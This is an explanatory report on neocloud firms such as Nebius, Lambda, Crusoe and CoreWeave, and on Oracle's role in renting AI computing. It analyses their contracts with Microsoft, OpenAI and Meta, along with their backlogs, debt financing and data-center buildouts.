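# Neoclouds and Oracle as challengers to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud in AI computing

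## What a neocloud is, and how Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe differ

A cloud company owns computers in large data centers and rents them out over the internet, so customers can run software without buying their own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the "big three", lead this business. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, considers them the largest clouds overall and almost certainly the largest for AI work. They offer a very broad range of services, so a bank can rent storage, databases, security tools and ordinary processors from a single supplier.

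A neocloud is a newer cloud company whose main business is renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out very many calculations at once. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The big three also rent out GPUs, but neoclouds concentrate on them and don't offer most of the big three's other services, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025).

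In October 2025, Synergy named CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as the leading neoclouds. OpenAI is better understood as a customer of this industry, because it rents nearly all its computing from others and sells chatbot subscriptions. There are also dozens of smaller neoclouds, including the British startup Nscale and the Australian company IREN, which used to mine cryptocurrency. Oracle, the long-established database company, competes for the same AI contracts but is not a neocloud, because it runs a general cloud.

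Hyperscaler is a looser term for operators of very large global data-center fleets. Epoch AI applies it to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and notes that some people add Oracle. Meta has no cloud division and rents from neoclouds for its own AI computing, whereas Microsoft is both their customer and their competitor.

### Building, owning, renting out and using

Up to four companies can be involved in providing and using a single GPU. One builds the data center, including its power supply and cooling, another owns the chips, a third rents them out, and a fourth uses them to train or run a model. Google does much of this itself. In the neocloud business, different companies often fill these roles, so a claim that a company "has" a given amount of AI computing could refer to any of the four roles.

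Two of Microsoft's deals show that neoclouds differ in how much they build themselves. In New Jersey, an operator called DataOne is building the data center from which Nebius serves Microsoft, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Business Insider. In Texas, IREN is building four data centers itself and agreed to buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell to serve a five-year Microsoft contract, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025). Microsoft rents some neocloud computing onward to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, so a business that pays Azure may be running its model on a neocloud's chips.

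Epoch AI assigns chips to the cloud company that provides them, even when another company uses them. If Microsoft reserves a neocloud's chips for five years, they still count as the neocloud's. Ownership statistics can therefore show computing capacity spreading to new companies even when an established company holds the right to use it.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 GPU. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit performance. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip Google designed, has a peak of about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, and a chip with slow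 memory or a slow network can do less useful work than its peak suggests.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Under one such five-year agreement, Microsoft owes Nebius up to $17.4 billion regardless of how much it uses the chips, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), which drew on Nebius's annual report, filed on April 30, 2026. Backlog is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Company filings report most or all of it as "remaining performance obligations". Even when customers are firmly committed, earning that revenue can depend on buildings that do not exist yet.

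### Why there was room for new companies

The best-documented reason is a shortage of data-center capacity. Microsoft, like its peers, was struggling to get enough in late 2025, Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). The shortage continued into July 2026, when Microsoft was still giving chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, ahead of Azure's customers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*. Neoclouds had capacity to sell because they had already secured power and chips, the two things that delay new sites, according to The American Bazaar's account of Microsoft's leasing. Several neoclouds started in cryptocurrency mining, which probably helped because miners also need a lot of electricity in one place.

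A further explanation, with less evidence behind it than the shortage, is that Nvidia favors neoclouds because they don't design their own chips. Google sells computing on its TPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips. Analysts infer that Nvidia would rather strengthen buyers who cannot replace its products than depend on three who might. Nvidia's venture arm has invested in Lambda, and CoreWeave is regularly the first customer to receive Nvidia's newest server racks, according to Tom's Hardware. These facts make the inference reasonable but don't prove it, since a supplier may also ship first to whoever can install fastest and invest in a customer simply because it is growing quickly.

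### Nebius

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is the successor to the international business of the Russian internet company Yandex, from which it separated in 2024. Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh runs Nebius. It is the only one of the three companies that is publicly traded, so its figures are the most reliable.

Nebius's revenue was $981 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 571% from a year earlier, and $1.96 billion for the first nine months, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). Renting out AI computing brought in $974 million of the quarter's total, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). In the same nine months, Nebius spent $15.43 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets, nearly eight times its revenue, based on figures in ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). It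 expects capital expenditure of $27 billion for all of 2026 and $40–45 billion in 2027, when it forecasts revenue of $12–13 billion.

Nebius said in November 2026 that it had contracts for 4 gigawatts of power and aimed for 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Contracted power is a right to draw electricity at some future site, so it is a poor measure of how many GPUs are running today.

Nebius signed its first very large customer, Microsoft, in September 2025. Nearly $7 billion of the $17.4 billion contract comes upfront, according to The Energy Mag, so Microsoft is in effect helping to finance the chips it will rent. Two months later, Nebius (2025) announced an agreement with Meta worth about $3 billion over five years. Nebius told shareholders that the Meta contract would have been bigger if it had had more capacity available, TechInformed reported. Nebius later signed a much larger five-year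 deal with Meta, worth up to $27 billion. In June, S&P Global (2026) listed that deal among more than $45 billion of long-term agreements.

Microsoft and Meta very likely make up most of Nebius's contracted business, though the available figures don't give an exact share. Nebius's backlog stood at $38.7 billion on September 30, 2026. The Microsoft contract and the larger Meta deal total about $44 billion at their maximum values. This is more than the whole backlog, so either some of the "up to" money is not yet firm or Nebius has already earned part of it, and probably both are true. The two companies' share of current revenue is also unclear, because it depends on whose capacity came online first.

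Nebius's newer contracts have better terms for the company. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion, with customers prepaying 50–60% of the related capital expenditure, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. For qualifying third-quarter contracts, prepayments exceeded the related capital expenditure. Management expects prepayments, loans secured on customer contracts and the company's own cash to cover 75–85% of capital expenditure in 2027. On a budget of $40–45 billion, that leaves roughly $6–11 billion to raise elsewhere.

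At the third-quarter pace, Nebius would need about ten years to earn its backlog, so the contracts only make sense if it builds very quickly. But the later stages of the New Jersey project have slipped into the first half of 2027. Management says the customer contracts remain in force. DataOne had difficulty getting permits for its generators, then met new delays when it tried to switch to fuel cells. In September 2026, regulators fined it $1 million for running generators without permission. DataOne's permit problems can delay the revenue Nebius earns from renting out chips.

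### Lambda

Lambda is a California company that became known for renting GPUs to individual developers and small research teams, who tend to want a few chips for a few days. Its recent growth comes from leasing whole clusters to very large customers for years at a time.

In November 2025 Lambda signed a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft. In August 2026 it borrowed about $1 billion from private lenders to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*), citing Bloomberg. Lambda owns the chips and carries the debt, while Microsoft decides what runs on them. Lambda had already borrowed $917 million for chips earlier in the year (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*).

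Lambda forecasts revenue of more than $1.5 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药”* (2026). By October 2026 it was raising up to $4 billion ahead of a stock market listing, at a valuation of $14.5 billion before the new money. The headline of 东方财富网's *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026) put its orders at $50 billion. That would be more than 30 times the year's expected revenue and more than Nebius's entire backlog, though Lambda's sales are perhaps half of Nebius's. The figure warrants caution until Lambda publishes a prospectus, partly because "orders" may include agreements that an auditor would not count as remaining performance obligations.

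Microsoft's share of Lambda's revenue and the amount of computing capacity Lambda operates are not public, but the borrowing shows that Microsoft rents a sizeable block of Lambda's newest chips.

### Crusoe

Crusoe started in 2018 as an energy business. Oil wells often release natural gas that isn't worth piping away, so operators burn it off in a flare. Crusoe used that gas to generate electricity for mining cryptocurrency. It then began building data centers for AI, and later renting out GPUs itself.

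Crusoe builds data centers for OpenAI's Stargate program, most prominently at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies the computing. In its own cloud, Crusoe supplies the GPUs as well. Its largest publicly known cloud contract is with Jane Street, a trading firm, and is worth roughly $13 billion over five years, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026). That averages roughly $2.6 billion a year. Jane Street is neither a hyperscaler nor an AI laboratory, and no contract of comparable size at Nebius or Lambda has a publicly named customer of that type.

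OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta are customers too. Crusoe is private and has not published its revenue, its GPU capacity or the share of revenue each customer provides. In September 2026 it raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*), three times its valuation of October 2025. Its plans include Spark, a line of small modular data centers that it can truck to places with spare power, which is close to its original idea of taking the computers to the energy.

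### Microsoft's leases

Microsoft is a customer of all three companies, and Bloomberg reported on November 4, 2025 that it had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds. About $23 billion of this was for access to some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips through Nscale in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas. BeBeez's *Microsoft's neocloud spending surpasses $60bn* (2025) reports that estimates in October 2025 had stood at $33 billion. The website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives a fuller breakdown. It is a weak source, but its figures add up to about $64 billion, which is consistent with Bloomberg's total.

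| Neocloud | Microsoft's commitment, as reported in November 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | about $23 billion | Bloomberg |
| Nebius | up to $19.4 billion | MEXC |
| CoreWeave | over $10 billion | MEXC |
| IREN | $9.7 billion | Bloomberg |
| Lambda | over $2 billion | MEXC |

In the quarter to June 30, 2026, Microsoft took on more than $130 billion of new data-center leases, which brought its leases not yet begun to $329.1 billion, according to 钟 (2026), in *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速*. These later totals can't be used to update the $60 billion figure, because they cover leases of every kind, including buildings that Microsoft will fill with its own chips.

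Microsoft has publicly cited speed as its reason. The American Bazaar quoted Scott Guthrie, the head of its cloud business, as saying that the company was in "land-grab mode" on AI and had decided not to let capacity constrain it. In November 2026 Microsoft also cited flexibility, describing a mix of its own data centers, leased ones and outside providers. Tom's Hardware reported a third motive, that Microsoft uses leased chips for internal work and keeps its own data centers for paying customers. Epoch AI observed that some neocloud capacity goes to Azure customers, and both accounts can be true if each describes only part of that capacity.

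Price may also matter, though Microsoft has not said so. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from company filings that Microsoft pays IREN about $9.7 million a year per megawatt. It put construction costs, spread over five years, at $8.6–11.4 million a year per megawatt. On those numbers, Microsoft's payments do little more than cover construction. Nebius's contracts from the third quarter of 2026 bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt. A buyer who signed a long contract early got a very good price, and the neocloud got a contract it could show lenders.

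By late 2026 Microsoft was using the flexibility. In October it pulled out of Nscale's planned data center in Essex after delays in connecting the site to the grid, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). It also declined an option for a further 700 megawatts at Nscale's Texas site but kept its existing agreement there. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that late deliveries by neoclouds had lowered the year's capital expenditure forecast by $5 billion. *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft then began reviewing its projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale and dropping some that it considered risky. On November 5, shares in IREN and Nebius each fell by roughly 20%. A take-or-pay clause obliges Microsoft to pay for capacity it leaves idle, but it gives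 much less protection to a neocloud whose data center is late or that was counting on another contract.

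## CoreWeave: dependence on Microsoft, then on a few AI buyers

CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times that of Nebius. In 2024 and 2025, it earned more from Microsoft than from all its other customers combined.

CoreWeave launched its cloud platform in 2020 and filed to go public on March 3, 2025 (Garfinkle, Fortune, 2025). Its *Prospectus*, dated March 27, 2025, gives the first detailed account of its finances. At the end of 2024 the company ran more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers, most of them in leased space, up from about 17,000 GPUs in three data centers two years earlier.

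### Microsoft's share of revenue

Microsoft provided 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Microsoft and a second, unnamed customer together provided 77% in 2024, and no other customer reached 10%.

This concentration came with a shift to take-or-pay contracts, which made up 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, 88% in 2023 and 96% in 2024. In 2022, most revenue still came from customers who paid by the hour for what they used. Take-or-pay contracts typically run for two to five years and are so large that few companies can sign one.

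| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16 million | $229 million | $1.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million | $1.2 billion |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 16% (unnamed) | 35% (Microsoft) | 62% (Microsoft) | 67% (Microsoft) |
| Remaining performance obligations at year-end | not given | $9.9 billion | $15.1 billion | $60.7 billion |

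The 2025 column comes from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the others from the prospectus.

In the risk disclosures it must give investors, CoreWeave warned that losing a top customer, or a large cut in that customer's spending, would harm its business. Customers might build competing infrastructure, redesign their systems to need less computing, or decline to renew. Microsoft already runs a competing cloud and designs its own AI chips. Take-or-pay contracts protect CoreWeave until they end, so the danger is greatest at renewal, when the chips are several years old.

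CoreWeave also had $7.9 billion of debt at the end of 2024, about four times that year's revenue. The stock offering totaled $1.5 billion at $40 a share, and CoreWeave planned to use about $1 billion of the proceeds to repay a loan at 9.65% interest.

### OpenAI and Meta enter the backlog

In March 2025, shortly before CoreWeave's listing, OpenAI agreed to pay the company up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. CoreWeave issued $350 million in shares to OpenAI alongside the contract. It deducts their value from the revenue it expects, which leaves $11.55 billion.

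In September 2025, CoreWeave received two more large orders, one from OpenAI for up to $6.5 billion through May 2031 and one from Meta for up to $14.2 billion through December 2031. According to Fortune (2025), these orders and a contract from Poolside, an AI startup, raised CoreWeave's backlog from about $30 billion to $55.6 billion in one quarter.

Even so, Microsoft's share of revenue rose to 67% in 2025, and again no other customer reached 10%. In the same annual report, CoreWeave said that no single customer made up more than 35% of its backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year. CoreWeave doesn't name the customer behind the 35%, but some arithmetic suggests that it was probably OpenAI rather than Microsoft.

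At the start of 2025, about $12.8 billion of CoreWeave's $15.1 billion backlog, or 85%, was almost certainly Microsoft's. That amount is 48% of the backlog and the new OpenAI contract combined, which fits the prospectus's statement that Microsoft made up less than half of that total. Microsoft then paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion during 2025. If it signed nothing new, about $9.4 billion remained, or 14% of the $66.8 billion backlog at the end of the year. OpenAI's March and September commitments add up to as much as $18.4 billion, or 28%, and Meta's September order is worth up to 21%. Any new Microsoft contract would raise Microsoft's share, but it would have had to commit about $14 billion more to reach 35%.

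Microsoft accounted for two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue but a much smaller share of its backlog because the two figures cover different periods. The revenue came from data centers that were already running, mostly for Microsoft, while much of the backlog was for capacity that CoreWeave had yet to deliver to OpenAI and Meta.

CoreWeave's backlog is also slightly larger than its remaining performance obligations, which were $60.7 billion at the end of 2025, because it includes other amounts the company expects to earn under committed contracts. All of this revenue depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. In November 2025, the company already had to lower its revenue forecast because an outside developer had fallen behind on a large data center, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025).

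By mid-2026 the backlog had reached $104.2 billion, with about $25 billion in further commitments, according to Fortune (2026). Those commitments probably explain most of the third-quarter increase, which brought the backlog to $132.5 billion at the end of September. The backlog is now twice as large as at the end of 2025, so the customer shares from that date are a poor guide to its current makeup.

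Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue is very likely falling in 2026. If Microsoft kept paying at its 2025 rate, it would provide about a quarter of the $13–13.3 billion that CoreWeave forecasts for the year, or about a third at the faster pace of late 2025. CoreWeave is therefore becoming less of an extension of Microsoft's cloud, but it still expects a few customers to dominate its revenue. As it relies less on Microsoft, which is very creditworthy, it takes on more risk that OpenAI, which is much less financially secure, can't pay.

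### Borrowing against contracts and chips

CoreWeave could not have bought its chips out of its own income, which was tiny when it started. Instead it borrows against the contracts of its customers, in a cycle that the prospectus describes in detail:

1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract and usually pays part of the price upfront. At the end of 2024 these prepayments averaged 15–25% of a contract's total value.
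2. Lenders agree to a loan, with the chips and the customer's future payments as collateral. CoreWeave draws the money in stages as it builds.
3. CoreWeave orders the chips at about the time the customer signs, pays for them on delivery and installs them, which typically takes three months.
4. The customer starts paying every month. The payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan, and CoreWeave keeps what is left. In the final months the customer usually pays nothing, because its prepayment covers them.

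The first of these loans, in July 2023, was for $2.3 billion, and a second, in May 2024, was for $7.6 billion. CoreWeave was losing money and had annual revenue of $229 million, but it could borrow this much because lenders were largely judging whether Microsoft and similar customers would pay, and not only whether CoreWeave itself was a good risk.

CoreWeave estimated at the end of 2024 that it would recover its investment in a typical contract in about 2.5 years, and its contracts lasted about four years on average. These figures make the contracts look more profitable than they are, because the estimate subtracts the customer's prepayment from the investment, and CoreWeave has to give that money back later as free months.

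A rough example using CoreWeave's own averages shows how much this matters. A four-year, $1 billion contract with a 20% prepayment brings in $250 million a year. In 2024 CoreWeave kept 64% of its revenue before interest, tax and depreciation, which would be $160 million a year here. A payback time of 2.5 years implies that CoreWeave spent $400 million beyond the $200 million prepayment, so the equipment cost $600 million. Over four years the contract yields $640 million, $40 million more than the equipment cost. Interest of about 10% on a $400 million loan, repaid evenly over the four years, would come to roughly $80 million.

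On these numbers, the first contract pays for the chips but not all of the interest, so the profit has to come from renting the chips out again. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A 15% prepayment, which implies cheaper equipment, gives a small profit instead. In either case, the business depends heavily on how much rental income four-year-old GPUs can bring in.

CoreWeave's debt grew to about $21.4 billion by the end of 2025, based on figures in Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026). The average interest rate on its debt fell by more than three percentage points during the year. By then, CoreWeave had also begun to sell unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular chips or contracts. Two of these bonds pay high rates of 9% or more because they carry greater risk.

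### Nvidia's several roles

Nvidia is CoreWeave's most important supplier. At the time of the listing, all the GPUs in CoreWeave's data centers came from Nvidia, because customers' contracts specified Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave had no long-term agreement guaranteeing supply, so its suppliers could raise prices at short notice or decline new orders.

Nvidia is also a shareholder and a customer. It invested in CoreWeave before the listing and bought another $2 billion of its stock in January 2026. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an unusual contract, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032.

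Critics of these ties say Nvidia is paying for its own sales. It invests in CoreWeave, CoreWeave spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent the chips if nobody else will. But the amounts are modest relative to the rest of the business. The $2 billion investment is about 5% of what CoreWeave plans to spend on chips, data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026, and the $6.3 billion rental promise is less than 5% of the backlog in September 2026. Nvidia's support probably matters more as reassurance to lenders, who can expect at least one buyer for some idle chips. If demand fell across the industry, Nvidia's promise would cover only a small part of CoreWeave's capacity, and Nvidia's own sales would suffer too.

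### The third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 168% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. The net loss grew to $709 million from $110 million a year earlier, as dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) confirms.

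Without the interest, CoreWeave would have made about $137 million, ignoring tax. The same calculation for the second quarter, when it lost $626 million and paid $640 million in net interest, gives $14 million. So the underlying business improved, but the $137 million would have covered less than a fifth of its interest.

The backlog is about ten times the revenue CoreWeave forecasts for 2026. At the end of 2025, its contracts averaged about five years in length. If that still holds, CoreWeave would have to earn roughly $26 billion a year to work through the backlog on schedule, twice its 2026 forecast. It has the customers for that growth but does not yet have all the data centers it needs.

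Building them is very expensive. CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37–39 billion in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue. A year earlier, it had planned $12–14 billion for 2025 and told investors to expect well over twice as much in 2026. In the third quarter alone, its spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $7.5 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). CoreWeave must therefore keep raising money, even when investors view it unfavorably.

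### The sell-off and the turn to prepayments

CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell in October 2026. When it published its results on November 10, its market value was $22.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). This was less than its planned capital expenditure for the year. In June 2025, the shares held by outside investors alone had been worth $39.6 billion.

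Such a fall makes it more expensive to raise money from investors by selling shares or bonds. At a lower share price, CoreWeave has to give up more of the company for each dollar it raises. When its bonds trade at lower prices, their yields rise, and buyers of new bonds will demand similar yields. CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It can still borrow against contracts and chips, and those lenders are less exposed to doubts about the company as a whole.

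CoreWeave is also asking customers for more money in advance. It received $2.1 billion this way in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. The $9 billion would pay for about three months of capital expenditure at the average pace planned for 2026.

Prepayments don't count as debt and generally carry no explicit interest, but they oblige CoreWeave to deliver the capacity and leave it less cash to collect later, typically at the end of the contract. If older chips turn out to be worth little by then, CoreWeave will face low cash receipts and low chip values at the same time. The shift to prepayments also favors the richest buyers, since few companies can pay billions of dollars for computing they haven't received. That makes it harder for CoreWeave to broaden its customer base.

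One analyst whom Dina quoted called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even after the strong results. The company's own figures partly support this view. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out the cost of stock compensation and some other expenses but deducts the chips' loss of value, fell from 19% of revenue in 2024 to 13% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $128 million, or 5%. Revenue had multiplied, but each dollar of it left less to pay the lenders. A software company's margins usually improve as it grows because another customer costs little to serve, but CoreWeave has to buy more chips for every large contract.

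Rapid growth explains part of this, because CoreWeave takes on costs for new sites before those sites earn much. Its margins would probably recover if it stopped expanding, but it can't easily slow down because it has already promised the capacity to its customers. Interest did fall slightly as a share of revenue, from 25% in the second quarter to 23% in the third.

Management replies that the company builds only what customers have already ordered. In the annual report, chief executive Michael Intrator described the founders as risk managers who "never outrun our contracts". In November 2026 he said that growth had several sources of funding, including loans backed by contracts, operating cash flow and the expected prepayments. The company also raised its revenue forecast for the year, and its results halted the slide in its share price, according to Wheatley (2026) in *CoreWeave arrests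 stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

The reply is convincing about demand. In August 2026 CoreWeave described its capacity as effectively sold out. It is less convincing about profit, because a signed contract guarantees revenue but not a return on the chips. Management's best evidence for profit is that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, while the newest were renting at record prices, as Intrator said in August. If these prices last, CoreWeave can earn good money on equipment it has already paid off. But the prices reflect a severe shortage, and most of the OpenAI and Meta contracts run until 2030 or 2031. CoreWeave will then have to find new customers for a very large number of aging GPUs, possibly while its competitors are doing the same.

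## Oracle, Stargate and the OpenAI contracts

OpenAI, one of the customers behind CoreWeave's growth, has a far bigger contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, which rents out computing, had revenue of $7.4 billion in the quarter to August 31, 2026, according to Oracle (2026). That is about twice CoreWeave's latest quarterly revenue. The whole company made a net profit of $4.7 billion in the quarter. Because Oracle also sells databases and business software, its lenders, unlike CoreWeave's, have other income to rely on.

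### How a database company came to rent out GPUs

Oracle was late to the cloud. Its infrastructure business had revenue of only $10 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in May 2025, according to Oracle's *Financial Analyst Meeting 2025* (2025). AWS took in more than ten times as much in 2024.

Oracle usually leases data centers from developers instead of building them, so it could expand wherever a developer had already secured power. It also bought Nvidia chips in bulk from 2023 and rented them in large clusters to AI startups. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for a single site in Abilene, Texas.

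Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, so Oracle could not win OpenAI as a direct customer until Microsoft loosened that arrangement. In June 2024 the three companies agreed that OpenAI would use some Oracle capacity as an extension of Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. Microsoft dropped that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

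Microsoft probably gave way because it could not, or did not want to, build as fast as OpenAI wanted, but it kept OpenAI as a very large customer. By September 2026 Oracle was also selling access to OpenAI's models through its marketplace, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of Oracle's call with investors.

### What Stargate is

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate at the White House. They said they intended to invest $500 billion in American AI data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. The partners had not yet raised most of the money.

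The partners planned to invest through a joint venture, also called Stargate, with SoftBank responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations. OpenAI has since used the name for its data-center projects in general, including one in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI rents capacity from Oracle directly, not through the joint venture. Adding the announced $500 billion to the $300 billion Oracle contract would therefore count some data centers twice.

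In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites for Stargate. Oracle was to supply three of them, one in Shackelford County, Texas, one in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and one in the Midwest. Another Oracle site, in Michigan, followed in October.

### Who does what at Abilene

Crusoe builds the data centers at Abilene, with money from outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings, buys the Nvidia chips, and installs and runs them. OpenAI rents the computing capacity and trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Under Epoch AI's method, these chips count as Oracle's, although OpenAI decides what runs on them.

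By September 2026 Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at Abilene. They provide 618 megawatts, or 75% of the campus's capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That implies about 824 megawatts for the finished campus. The more common figure of 1.2 gigawatts probably includes power for cooling and other equipment. On November 20, 2026, Oracle described Abilene as nearly complete but gave no new capacity figure.

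Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in the quarter to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. The total for the six months was about 200,000. Abilene received just over 40% of the GPUs Oracle delivered to AI customers in the latest quarter. OpenAI is therefore already a large user of Oracle's new capacity, though most of the sites in its biggest contract have yet to open.

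### The contracts

| Date | Agreement | Capacity | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI uses Oracle capacity as an extension of Azure | not public | not public |
| By January 2025 | Abilene | about 1.2 gigawatts | not public |
| July 2025 | Further American sites | up to 4.5 gigawatts | over $300 billion over about five years |
| September 2025 | Possible expansion near Abilene | 0.6 gigawatts | no final contract |

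The Wall Street Journal reported the $300 billion contract in September 2025 and said payments would start in 2027. Later that month, OpenAI said the partnership was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle has confirmed that it has a contract with OpenAI, but its results announcements do not give the contract's value.

Oracle's results for the quarter to August 2025 indirectly support a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Its backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion, which Oracle attributed to four contracts with three customers. The $317 billion increase is large enough to include a $300 billion contract, with little room for another of that size. On the results call, Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, named OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and AMD as customers, according to Futuriom's *Oracle Shocks Wall Street* (2025).

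If OpenAI used all 4.5 gigawatts for five years, the $300 billion would come to about $13 million per megawatt per year. The real rate will differ because Oracle will open the sites gradually, but this estimate is closer to the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN than to the more than $25 million in Nebius's newest contracts. OpenAI, like Microsoft, appears to have locked in a good price before the shortage worsened.

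The only known cancellation is small by comparison. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion near Abilene. Work on the main contract has continued. Shackelford, the next campus of about a gigawatt, had all its permits by November 20, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips there within weeks.

### How quickly the backlog becomes revenue

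| End of quarter | Backlog | New contracts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | four very large contracts with three customers |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | Meta, Nvidia and others |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | mostly AI contracts for which customers fund the equipment |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | mostly AI contracts with prepaid or customer-supplied chips |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | more than $30 billion of AI contracts |

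Oracle expects to earn 13% of its $664 billion in booked future business (about $86 billion) within a year, according to the investment blog post *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026). Oracle's results announcement does not give the percentage, so it remains unconfirmed.

The $86 billion figure is plausible, though. A year earlier Oracle's quarterly filing put the first-year share of the backlog at 10% of $455.3 billion, or about $46 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. In September 2026 management said about half the backlog would become revenue within 36 months. That is $332 billion, or an average of $111 billion a year, so $86 billion would fit a first year in which many sites are still opening. Oracle also forecasts revenue of at least $90 billion for fiscal 2027, which implies about $71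 billion in the nine months to May 2027.

It is fairer to compare the $86 billion with Oracle's total revenue than with its cloud revenue, because the backlog also covers software support and other services that customers have already ordered. Total revenue was $19.3 billion in the latest quarter, or about $77 billion a year. Cloud revenue was only $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so comparing the $86 billion with that figure would exaggerate the increase.

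The $86 billion is also about one and a half times Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, which was $55.7 billion. This comparison makes Oracle's position look better than it is, because Oracle must pay for electricity, rent, staff and interest out of its revenue before it can recover the cost of any chips. Oracle plans to raise its capital expenditure to $90–95 billion in fiscal 2027, which is more than the $86 billion and about as much as its expected revenue for the year.

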